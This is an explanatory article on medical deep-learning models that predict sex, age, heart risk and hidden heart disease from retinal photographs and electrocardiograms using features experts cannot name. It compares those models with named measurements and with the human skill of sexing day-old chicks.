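# Scientific predictors that rely on features scientists cannot name

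## What it means to predict from a feature nobody can name

*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that can tell, with few mistakes, whether a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, came from a man or a woman. Ophthalmologists cannot do this. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), 26 of them looked at pairs of photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and picked out the man's eye 51.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Researchers have still not settled which features the network uses, and *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, March 2026) describes them as elusive.

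A model like this is an unexplained predictor, meaning that it predicts an outcome from data but experts cannot say what sign of the outcome it uses. Other such models detect hidden heart disease in normal-looking electrocardiograms, or gene mutations in stained slides of tumour tissue. A feature is a measurable property of the input that carries information about the outcome. It becomes a named feature once people can describe it, in words or with a simple measurement, well enough to look for it without the model. Extraction means turning what a model has learned into a hypothesis that people can state and test.

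### How a network comes to use features nobody chose

Older statistical methods start from a list of features chosen by a person. A researcher decides that the width of blood vessels might matter, measures it in every photograph, and has a computer calculate how much weight to give it. Most economic theory works in a similar way. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) gives the example of a classic model of how people value gambles. The model has one adjustable number, which represents aversion to risk, so an economist knows what the number means whatever value best fits the data.

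A deep neural network starts from the raw input instead. Poplin and colleagues' network took the colour values of the pixels and computed an answer through a long series of calculations with about 22 million adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights began at random, so the first answers were worthless. For each training photograph, the computer compared the network's answer with the patient's recorded sex, then shifted the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeated this through the collection and stopped when results on a held-back portion no longer improved.

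Nobody gave the network a description of blood vessels or of the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Training adjusted its weights only to reduce the error on the labels. The network can therefore use any pattern in the pixels that reduces the error, whether or not the pattern has a name, including patterns that come from the camera rather than the eye. Its features are the intermediate quantities it computes on the way to a prediction. Liang notes that in practice such features typically mean nothing to a human reader, though in a network trained on gambles they would ideally be familiar quantities such as a gamble's average payout.

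### Four reasons a feature can lack a name

"Experts can't say what it is" covers at least four situations, and people often run them together.

Sometimes experts have never looked for the feature. An ophthalmologist has no reason to judge sex from a retina when the patient is present, so a score at chance is poor evidence about what the eye could detect. After about 15 minutes of instruction and practice, the ophthalmologists that Delavari and colleagues tested improved to 65.9%, and 31 people with no experience of such images did just as well. In a related study, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred the mammograms (breast X-rays) from 720 screening exams to varying degrees and had ten radiologists and several networks look for cancer in them. For lesions in soft tissue, blurring worsened the networks'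 performance but made no difference to the radiologists'. The networks were therefore relying on fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists had marked as suspicious. The radiologists could see detail of this kind, since the border of a mass visibly softens when the image blurs, but their verdicts did not depend on it.

Experts may also see a sign they cannot name. Radiologists often report feeling that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to point to anything in it. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) recount in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* that radiologists detect abnormality better than chance after looking for half a second, even when the image shows the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or dates from years before a tumour appeared. Raat and colleagues tried to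 teach the skill without describing it. Fifteen people with no medical training worked through nine sessions of mammograms, and the only feedback was the correct category. Twelve improved, though a week later much of the gain on images without visible lesions had gone. So people can learn to detect a sign from labelled examples alone, much as a network does.

Human vision is another obstacle. People can quickly tell a straight line from a curved one, but they are slow and inaccurate at judging how long a line is or how sharply it bends. In one set of photographs that Delavari and colleagues measured, the vessels in men's retinas were on average about 2% longer in total than those in women's, while individuals of either sex varied by around 10%. This difference is easy to name as "longer vessels", but nobody will see it in a single photograph without a computer to measure it.

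The last possibility is that the signal has no short description. Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps, which show the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. For body mass index and one measure of blood pressure, the maps highlighted nothing in particular, and the team suggested that the signal might be spread across the whole image. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) concede that any concept a machine uses may have a description in ordinary language, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. A book-length description would not give a doctor anything to look for. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for such concepts.

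It is easy to put a feature in this last group too soon. *Glyph* (2026) describes a system for finding disease-related concepts inside medical AI models. Its developers could broadly interpret 52.5% of one model's image concepts, among those linked to future disease, from the matching radiology reports. When radiologists looked at the images themselves, they found that many of the remaining concepts also had an identifiable meaning, which the written reports had never mentioned.

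### Putting models and people on one scale

Comparing a network with a named feature or a person requires a common measure, usually the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.0.

Suppose a model scores six retinas for how likely each is to be a man's. The three men's retinas get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three women's get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The man's score is higher in eight of the nine possible man-woman pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, here 8/9, or about 0.89. Hanley and McNeil (1982) did the same calculation in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* for one reader who had rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale from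 definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans made 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUC was 0.893.

In a two-choice test, a person sees one case of each class and says which is which. The expected score can be compared directly with an AUC because, as Hanley and McNeil explain, computing an AUC from separate ratings amounts to forming such pairs at random and working out what the reader would have decided had they seen the two images side by side. This holds for any distribution of scores, provided the person has no bias towards, say, the picture on the left. The trained ophthalmologists scored 65.9% on a test of this kind, which is comparable to an AUC of 0.659.

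Percentages from single-picture tests are not comparable on that scale, because the person must also choose a cutoff between the classes. If the two classes are equally common and the impressions they make follow bell curves of equal width, someone who would get 80% right on pairs can get at most about 72% right on single pictures.

### The share recovered

Once somebody proposes a named feature, the obvious question is how much of the model's performance it accounts for. The share recovered is a simple answer:

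share recovered = (AUC of the named feature − 0.5) / (AUC of the model − 0.5)

A feature that predicts no better than chance gets 0%, and one that predicts as well as the model gets 100%. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) use a similar measure in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, dividing the above-chance accuracy achievable with a set of concepts by the network's above-chance accuracy. Liang reports that economists also rate a theory by its completeness, which is the fraction of the gap between a naive prediction and the best achievable one that the theory closes.

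The share of a model's above-chance performance that people recover depends heavily on which model is in the denominator. Take 65.9% as the score for the retinal signs the ophthalmologists had just learned. The network from which Delavari and colleagues had drawn those signs reached an AUC of 0.728 on photographs from a Vancouver hospital, so the share is about 70%. Poplin and colleagues' network, which had some 500 times as many training images, reached 0.97, which lowers the share to 34%. The 95% confidence interval around 0.728 runs from 0.667 to 0.789, so sampling error in that figure alone could put the share between 95% and 55%. A human score also depends on how well people can see the feature, so a computer that measured the same signs exactly might recover more.

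The two AUCs should also come from the same cases, but in published work they often don't. Yamashita and colleagues compared the 80.4% they reached with 42 hand-defined retinal measurements to the Google network's 97%. If both figures are AUCs, the share is about 65%, but the measurements come from healthy eyes on a Japanese island and the network's score comes from British and American patients.

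The shares that features recover individually also don't add up to the share they recover together. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example, which amounts to a model that outputs yes when an odd number of switches are on. Someone who knows the position of every switch but one can do no better than guess, so the share recovered stays at 0% until the last switch is known, when it jumps to 100%. Real features are rarely that extreme, but a feature that scores poorly alone may still matter in combination with others.

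A high share also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. The share recovered is based only on end results, and two predictors can agree on who is male for different reasons. Yeh and colleagues partly guard against this by feeding their concepts back through the later layers of the network itself.

### A human precedent: sexing day-old chicks

People were predicting from features they couldn't name well before neural networks. Egg producers want to separate out male chicks at once, but a rooster's comb appears only after a month. The genitals of newly hatched chicks look so alike that nobody could tell them apart by eye until the Japanese worked out how in the late 1920s. Professional sexers handle about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% right. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that when sexers are asked how they do it, they claim that in many cases they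 have no idea.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule that distinguishes male chicks from female ones. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of pictures, on and off, for almost twenty years without finding the difference. The two psychologists asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered, a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump bulges outward in males and is flat or concave in females. Some sexers had words for this difference, "round" and "pointy".

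People with no experience judged 18 pictures. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet on where to look and what shape to look for, and everyone judged the pictures again. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% among those who didn't. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. After reading the sheet, the novices also tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

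A minute of reading does not replace years of practice. The pictures came from articles on rare and difficult types, and a sexer cannot press on the bump in a photograph to see how its shape changes. Even after weighting for how common each type is, the professionals scored 84.1% on the pictures and the novices 89.8%, but professionals score far higher than either figure on live birds. The sexers recalled needing two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and then years to learn the rare types. For some of those types, the shape of the bump doesn't help, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought that sexers probably match the chick to remembered examples. The participants in the test judged single pictures, so none of these percentages is an AUC.

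Still, the case weakens any inference that no rule exists just because experts can't explain one. A single contrast in shape accounted for most of the professionals' judgments of those pictures, though the remaining odd cases seemed to need something else. Delavari and colleagues see the same pattern in their retinal work, where the rule was hard to find but both doctors and novices could apply it quickly. But Carlson could circle the spot with a pen, whereas the nearest equivalent for a network is a heat map, which marks a region without showing what in it matters.

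### Four views of what the models use

Researchers disagree about what these features are and whether they need names. Some think the models rely on traces of how people collected the data, such as the make of a scanner or the habits of a hospital, and that much of their apparent skill has little to do with the body. Others think the models detect specific signs that researchers can name with enough work. A third group thinks the signal consists of many weak cues, each nearly useless alone, that together have no short description. Still others say the features don't need names as long as the predictions stay accurate for new patients in new places.

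## Sex, age and heart risk from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues, a team at Google, wanted to estimate heart risk, and sex was only one of the factors they considered. Doctors usually estimate this risk with a calculator that combines facts such as age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, but some of these are often missing. In one American heart registry, fewer than 30% of patients had all the information the calculation needs, mostly because they lacked a cholesterol test. A photograph of the retina is quick and cheap, needs no blood sample, and shows blood vessels directly.

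The training photographs came from two sources. UK Biobank, a research project that follows 500,000 British volunteers, supplied 96,082 photographs of 48,101 people, most of them white and fairly healthy. EyePACS, an American service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, supplied nearly 1.7 million photographs of 236,234 patients, most of them Hispanic. UK Biobank used a single model of camera and EyePACS used several. The team tested its networks on photographs of 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 others from EyePACS.

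| Outcome | Measure | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | average error, mmHg | 6.42 | 7.83 |
| Body mass index | average error, units | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | average error, percentage points | 1.39 | 1.67 |

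The HbA1c figures are for EyePACS patients, and the rest are for UK Biobank participants. The baseline for sex and smoking is guessing, and for the other outcomes it is the error from predicting the group's average for everyone.

The predictions of blood pressure and heart risk were less surprising, because doctors already knew that high blood pressure damages the vessels of the retina, and researchers had linked the width of those vessels to heart disease. The blood pressure estimates were also rough, and they stopped rising once the true systolic pressure passed about 150 mmHg, where accuracy would matter most. The predictions of age and sex surprised ophthalmologists more. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, say that predicting sex this way was previously inconceivable to people who had spent their careers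 looking at retinas.

### How much of the heart prediction is age

The Google team also trained a network to predict major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, within five years of the photograph. Its AUC was 0.70. Age alone and systolic blood pressure alone each reached 0.66. Five facts that any clinic can collect (age, sex, smoking, body mass index and systolic pressure) together reached 0.72, the same as SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Adding the network to the five facts raised their AUC to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE left SCORE's AUC unchanged at 0.72.

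The photograph did about as well as the calculator but added almost nothing to it. The test was small and could have missed a modest benefit. Poplin and colleagues report 105 events in one place and 150 in another, and the 95% confidence interval for the network runs from 0.65 to 0.74. Still, age alone accounts for 80% of the network's above-chance performance, calculated in the same way as the share recovered. A network that can estimate age to within about three years could get most of the way to 0.70 by estimating age and little else.

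Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, looked for indirect predictions in retinal photographs of 3,000 people from the Qatar Biobank. Their network explained 54% of the variation in testosterone between people, but only 3% when trained on women alone and 4% when trained on men alone. The smaller training sets can't account for the drop, because training on a random half of the mixed data still gave 48%. The network had in effect been predicting testosterone by detecting each person's sex, since men have far more testosterone than women.

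The network predicted blood pressure better than a simple formula based on age and sex. When trained on women alone, it explained 44% of the variation in their systolic pressure, but only 19% among men. The network trained on everyone explained 40% of the variation across the whole test group, but only 23% to 30% within each age band up to 50, and 4% among people over 50, the group in which heart disease is most common.

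Kim, Noh and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Effects of hypertension, diabetes, and smoking on age and sex prediction*, that all three conditions raise the age a network predicts from a retinal photograph. The gap between a person's predicted and actual age might therefore measure damage to the body. A 2025 review, *Integrating electrocardiogram and fundus images for early detection of cardiovascular diseases*, describes RetiAGE, a model that estimates biological age from the retina and predicts cardiovascular deaths independently of actual age and other physical indicators. It also covers Reti-CVD, a retinal score for cardiovascular disease that its developers validated on UK Biobank data.

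A score can be associated with heart deaths among people of the same age and still barely change the order in which a calculator ranks patients. To find out whether the photograph is worth taking, researchers have to compare the calculator with and without it, as the Google team did. The question of what the models measure also remains open. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* warns that heat maps alone are not enough for clinical decisions, and that researchers have yet to establish a causal link between the image features and heart disease.

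### Sex prediction in other hands

Other teams trained their own networks because Google did not share its network for independent testing, as Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) note in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Their network reached 82.9% accuracy on UK Biobank photographs, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 if the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

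Korot and colleagues, clinicians who wrote no code, uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The resulting network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. They then did an external validation, which means testing the unchanged model on data from another place, machine or population. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs of 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

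Nearly all of that fall came from diseased eyes. The network was right for 85.4% of the 144 patients with no damage near the fovea, the small pit in the retina that gives the sharpest vision, but for only 69.4% of the 108 with such damage. The same service did worse on other tasks, reaching only 0.64 for smoking and failing to predict age, which it could handle only as age bands.

Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) predicted sex from 172,170 retinal photographs of 9,956 Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore (*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*). The AUC was 0.87 for a single photograph and 0.94 when they combined all of a person's photographs. The AUC was lower for people over 65 (0.90) than for younger adults (0.96). On photographs centred on the optic disc, it was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants.

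Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, used 135,667 photographs from the eye clinic in Bern, including diseased eyes and poor-quality images. Their model predicted sex from these photographs with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.80. They also tested optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the layers of the retina in cross-section. The AUC was 0.84 for a single OCT slice and 0.90 for a full scan of 49 slices, rising to 0.95 for full scans of healthy eyes.

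The amount of data explains little of the difference between these scores. Gerrits and colleagues matched Google's 0.97 with only 3,000 people, using four photographs of each from one type of camera at one site. Bern had many more photographs but the lowest score, most likely because its patients had eye diseases. Except for the Moorfields test, all these figures come from people in the same collection as the training data. But several teams found the signal independently, in different populations and with different cameras, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one clinic.

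### From a place to a feature

Most evidence suggests that the signal lies in the optic disc, the larger vessels and the macula, the central area around the fovea. Poplin and colleagues showed 100 heat maps for each outcome to three ophthalmologists, who didn't know what the network was predicting. The maps for systolic blood pressure highlighted the vessels in 98% of cases. The maps for sex highlighted the disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%, and half also highlighted areas that matched no particular structure. The team made these maps with smaller, weaker networks trained only for that purpose, so the maps are indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

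Dieck and colleagues instead moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how much the network's score changed when the square hid each part. The area around the disc mattered strongly in 80% of 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula in about half. The evidence may also lie in different places in women and men. In people with diabetic eye disease, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports heat maps that highlight the macula in women and the disc and outer vessels in men.

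Photographs that lack the disc or macula are a more direct test, but the results conflict. Munk and colleagues checked 260 predictions by hand. Their network was right for 145 of the 206 photographs that showed both structures and 25 of the 54 that did not, so they concluded that it performed at chance without them. Betzler and colleagues, however, got an AUC of 0.69 from 649 photographs that missed the disc. With only 54 photographs, Munk's test can't exclude a true accuracy of up to about 60%, so a weak signal elsewhere in the retina would fit both results. Korot and colleagues also found a signal in poor-quality photographs. Their network was right for 77% of the 714 that specialists had rejected because they couldn't see the disc, macula and vessels well enough.

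None of this gives a doctor a specific feature to look for. The optic disc has a size, an outline and a colour, and vessels leave it at various angles. A network could use any of these, or several at once.

Dieck and colleagues' work shows how hard it can be to name the feature a network uses, even when the part of the retina it relies on is known. They first guessed that the size or position of the disc and fovea might matter, and drew boxes around both in 15,000 photographs, but the boxes' measurements overlapped heavily between the sexes. They also tested whether the network was detecting a patchwork in women's light-sensitive cells, which might arise because each cell in a woman's body switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X and so no patchwork, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female.

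The team had to look through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with high scores before they noticed that the angle between certain vessels leaving the disc differed between men and women. They built an online quiz that taught this cue, and 210 people finished it. The players scored 54% on average and the best reached about 70%, compared with 82.9% for the network. The 54% average would correspond to roughly 56% on pairs of pictures, well below the 65.9% that Delavari and colleagues' ophthalmologists later reached after learning a fuller set of signs.

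### Predicting sex from hand-made measurements

Dieck and colleagues were replying to a Japanese group that had predicted sex without a neural network. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested how well measurements that eye researchers already used could predict sex in combination. They photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women with an average age of 26. For each eye they recorded 39 numbers, including the angles of the main vessels, how oval the optic disc was, and the red, green and blue intensity at eight spots around it. They combined these numbers in a regression model and tested it on each eye after fitting it to the other 111. The model's AUC was 0.779, which the abstract reports as an accuracy of 77.9%.

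The measured differences between men and women were small compared with the variation between individuals. The angle of the upper artery on the temple side averaged 64° in men and 58° in women, with a standard deviation of 11° or 12° within each sex. If the angles follow bell curves, a randomly chosen man has a wider angle than a randomly chosen woman about 65% of the time. Colour distinguished the sexes better than this angle did. Women's retinas were bluer and greener, and blue intensity just beside the disc would by itself give an AUC of about 0.75 under the same assumption. On these figures, the other 38 measurements added little, though the best of 39 always looks somewhat better than it really is.

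The cause of the colour difference between male and female retinas is unclear. Yamashita and colleagues attribute the redder male retina to a thinner choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina, because a thin choroid lets its large vessels show through. But Munk and colleagues cite research that found thicker choroids in men. Dieck and colleagues found no colour difference in their own photographs, probably because they had evened out the colours before training. Their network still scored 82.9% at predicting sex, so colour can't be the only sign of sex in the photographs.

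With only 36 women in the sample, the result could also have been due to chance. The group's later study of 1,653 adults on the island of Kumejima, which gave 80.4%, makes that less likely. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, then tested whether the model was only detecting body size. Among people of the same sex, its scores did not correlate with height and correlated only slightly with eyeball length (about 0.12 in men and 0.13 in women).

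In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) also followed 109 schoolchildren for three years and took 54 measurements of each child's right eye. The AUC for predicting sex from these measurements was 0.563 at age eight and a half, 0.461 a year later, then 0.655, and 0.731 at eleven and a half. With so few children, anything between about 0.39 and 0.61 is compatible with guessing, so the first two figures show no clear signal. The later rise fits the group's suggestion that the differences emerge with puberty. But the estimates are unstable, as an earlier analysis of 119 children aged eight and a half from the same project gave 0.632.

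Only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls aged eleven and a half, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. The group concluded that no one or two features could explain results like Google's, and that researchers should combine as many measurements as possible. This approach has not yet matched the Google network's accuracy, and in their 2026 paper Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may miss part of what distinguishes the sexes.

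## Hidden heart disease, age and sex from the electrocardiogram

Cardiologists have named parts of the electrocardiogram (ECG) for more than a century, so researchers can compare a network with many more named features in ECGs than in retinal images. A standard 12-lead ECG records the heart's electrical activity for ten seconds through electrodes on the chest, arms and legs. Each lead is a voltage between two electrodes, or groups of them, and shows the activity from one direction.

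Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves on an electrocardiogram. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the electrical signal spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that appears as the signal spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover. A cardiologist checks the rate and rhythm, the height and duration of each wave, the gaps between waves, and the signal's overall direction. A computer can calculate four of the twelve leads from two others, so a network needs only eight. At 500 readings a second from each lead, a 10-second recording contains 40,000 numbers.

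### Weak pumping

In 2019, researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, published three studies of networks trained on ECGs. In the first, they trained a network to detect hearts that pump weakly. Doctors usually judge this by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pushes out, and they normally need an ultrasound scan (an echocardiogram) to measure it. Up to 6% of people may have a reduced ejection fraction without symptoms, according to a review from the same group by Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*.

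The Mayo team trained its network on 44,959 patients who had had both tests, and defined a weak heart as one with an ejection fraction of 35% or less. On 52,870 other patients, the AUC was 0.93. HealthDay (2019) reports that the network caught 86.3% of the weak hearts and correctly cleared 85.7% of the rest. About 8% of the test patients had a weak heart (Mayo Clinic, 2019), so only about one in three of the patients the network flagged had one. When the team later tried the network on 3,874 new patients, the AUC was 0.92.

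### A rhythm that is absent from the recording

In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting together. The P waves disappear from the ECG and the beats become irregular. The condition raises the risk of stroke, but in many people it comes and goes without symptoms, and an ECG taken between episodes shows a normal rhythm.

Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network only on ECGs with a normal rhythm. Some came from patients who had atrial fibrillation, or the closely related atrial flutter, on at least one other recording. The team used normal traces from these patients taken no earlier than 31 days before the first abnormal recording. The comparison patients had no such recording and no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation on file. The test used one normal trace from each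 of 36,280 patients, of whom 3,051 had the condition. The AUC was 0.87, and it rose to 0.90 when the team took each patient's highest score from a month of traces.

Detecting atrial fibrillation from a normal ECG is the strangest of the Mayo results, because the arrhythmia is not happening during the recording. A weak heart is weak while the ECG is running, so it is not very surprising that its electrical activity differs somehow. Paul Friedman, a cardiologist on the team, compared the feat to looking at the ocean today and telling that there were big waves yesterday (Healio, *AI may identify AF in patients during normal sinus rhythm*, 2019).

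The most likely explanation is that the atria of these patients have changed physically. Attia and colleagues suggest that enlarged chambers, scarring and thickened muscle cells cause faint changes in the ECG between episodes. The arrhythmia may also be present during some ECGs that look normal. They cite a study in which nearly a quarter of patients with such ECGs had fibrillation in a small pouch of the left atrium. Nobody has confirmed that the network uses either kind of sign. *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation*, a review from January 2026, still describes lasting atrial disease as the premise of this work.

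The result is also less of a forecast than it first appears, because more than half of the positive test traces came from within a week of the first recorded episode, and many came after it. When the team used only traces recorded after the first episode, the AUC was 0.90. Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, likewise found that detection was especially good when they included later traces. Siontis and colleagues therefore describe the Mayo network as detecting nearly concurrent atrial fibrillation rather than predicting long-term risk.

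Treatment could explain part of the gain from later traces, because some atrial fibrillation drugs alter the ECG. Siontis and colleagues describe another network that estimated blood levels of one such drug, dofetilide, from the ECGs of 42 people. Its estimates correlated with the true levels at 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the standard measurement doctors use to monitor the drug.

### ECG age, and errors that carry information

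The third study, *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (Attia, Friedman and colleagues, 2019), used ECGs from 499,727 patients to develop one network for sex and another for age. On 275,056 other patients, the AUC for sex was 0.97, the same as for Google's retinal network. The age estimates were off by 6.9 years on average, twice the retinal network's error, but the Mayo patients' ages varied much more. If their ages follow a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by about 13 years, so the ECG and retinal networks each cut the error of such a guess roughly in half.

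The team then randomly picked 100 patients whose ECGs spanned at least two decades. Patients whose ECG age exceeded their real age by more than seven years were more likely to have had a heart attack, high blood pressure, coronary disease or a weak heart. One man's ECG age was well above his real age after several heart attacks. At 54 he received the heart of a 16-year-old donor, and his ECG age fell to 50. It fell again at 60, when he had lost weight and stopped taking medicines for blood pressure and diabetes. Since a teenager's heart gave an ECG age of 50, the estimate probably depends on the rest of the body, or on surgery and drugs, as well as on the heart.

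Those 100 patients had many ECGs because doctors had reasons to order them, so they were probably sicker than most people. The comparison also concerned illnesses they already had, while later researchers looked at what happened next. Kim, Kwon and colleagues, in *Electrocardiographic Aging and Sex Misclassification Derived From Artificial Intelligence*, used records from a hospital in Seoul and found that a high ECG age and a mismatch between ECG sex and recorded sex were both associated with the risk of atrial fibrillation. By September 2026, *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information* had combined the same two errors with genetic data.

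Every false positive lowers a model's AUC, but some false positives may be early or undiagnosed cases. In the study of weak pumping, patients with a false positive were four times as likely as patients with a negative result to develop a weak heart over an average of 3.4 years. Siontis and colleagues suggest that the network detects changes inside the heart's cells before the pumping declines.

*Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022) describes a non-randomised trial that looked for undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in patients with risk factors for stroke. The patients wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. According to *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine*, the monitors detected the condition in 48 of the 633 patients whom the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk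 (1.6%). So some patients who would have counted as false positives did have atrial fibrillation, although the monitors did not detect it in 92% of the high-risk group.

Neither finding proves that the trace contains an early form of the disease. A network that only detected older or more damaged hearts would also flag the people most likely to fall ill later. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare people with the same age and medical history but different scores.

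### How far the standard measurements go

Many differences between men's and women's ECGs already have names. In *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025) found that men have larger QRS complexes in the chest leads and taller T waves. Cardiologists also knew, before anyone trained a network on ECGs, that with age the signal takes longer to pass from the atria to the ventricles, the QRS complex becomes lower and wider, and the heart's electrical axis shifts to the left.

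The Mayo team tested five standard measurements on a separate group of 35,000 people, and none was strong enough alone to explain the team's result for sex. The best was the duration of the QRS complex, with an AUC of 0.683. That is a share recovered of 39%, though the two AUCs come from different people.

Measurements do much better in combination. Zhang, Zaeri-Amirani and colleagues (2025) gave their models 177 measurements, but no raw traces, from each of 29,408 healthy people aged up to 21. The final version of the study, *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, reports an AUC for sex of between 0.65 and 0.82 in children up to 12 and 0.95 in teenagers and young adults. Sex hormones may explain the increase. *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis* (O'Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues, 2024) notes that a network's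 sex predictions correlate with hormone levels in adults.

*Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) provides the fairest comparison. It tests how well a neural network and several simpler models detect an ejection fraction below 35% in the same 11,518 Stanford patients.

| Model | AUC | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network on the raw trace | 0.94 | – |
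| Decision trees on 555 measurements | 0.92 | 95% |
| Weighted sum of 555 measurements | 0.90 | 91% |
| Weighted sum of five measurements | 0.86 | 82% |
| Best single measurement (T wave height in one lead) | 0.77 | 61% |

The 555 measurements came from the software that already processed the hospital's ECGs. The short list had five measurements that a doctor could take by hand: the height of the T wave in one lead, the duration and greatest downward deflection of the QRS complex in another, the heart rate, and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.

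Hughes and colleagues note that before deep learning, there was no reliable way to detect a weak heart from an ECG. Most of the information was in quantities that ECG software routinely measures, but doctors lacked a good way to combine them. The best combination, a set of decision trees, contains 6,350 cutoffs, so the rule as a whole has no short description even though each input has a name. The five-measurement model is somewhat less accurate, but its rule fits on one line. The neural network may not use these measurements, even though models built on them predict nearly as well.

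Atrial fibrillation seems harder to capture this way. Hughes and colleagues mention that an earlier simple model, built from a large set of measurements, did far worse than deep networks at detecting it in normal-rhythm traces. Siontis and colleagues think the Mayo network probably combines known risk signs, such as the height of the P wave, early beats from the atria and variation in heart rate, with others that nobody has identified.

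### Compressing a heartbeat into a few numbers

FactorECG learns its own measurements from ECGs, so it is not limited to those cardiologists thought to take. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each heartbeat into 21 numbers, called factors, and can generate a realistic heartbeat from them. Its developers trained it on the average heartbeat from each of more than a million ECGs, without labels showing who was ill. A person can raise or lower one factor, see how the generated heartbeat changes, and describe the change in words. The factors can then be used in an ordinary statistical model.

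Some of the factors match signs that cardiologists already recognise. In *Life threatening ventricular arrhythmia prediction in patients*, a study of 695 people with enlarged, weakened hearts, factor 8 corresponds to a longer P wave and a longer delay before the QRS complex, and factor 15 to a lower P wave. Both factors were associated with dangerous heart rhythms.

Patlatzoglou and colleagues measured how much accuracy this kind of compression loses. They trained their own autoencoder, in versions with up to 80 factors, on more than three million American and Brazilian ECGs. They then compared a range of models, from an ordinary neural network on the full trace to simple models on the factors, using patients from the same Boston hospital throughout.

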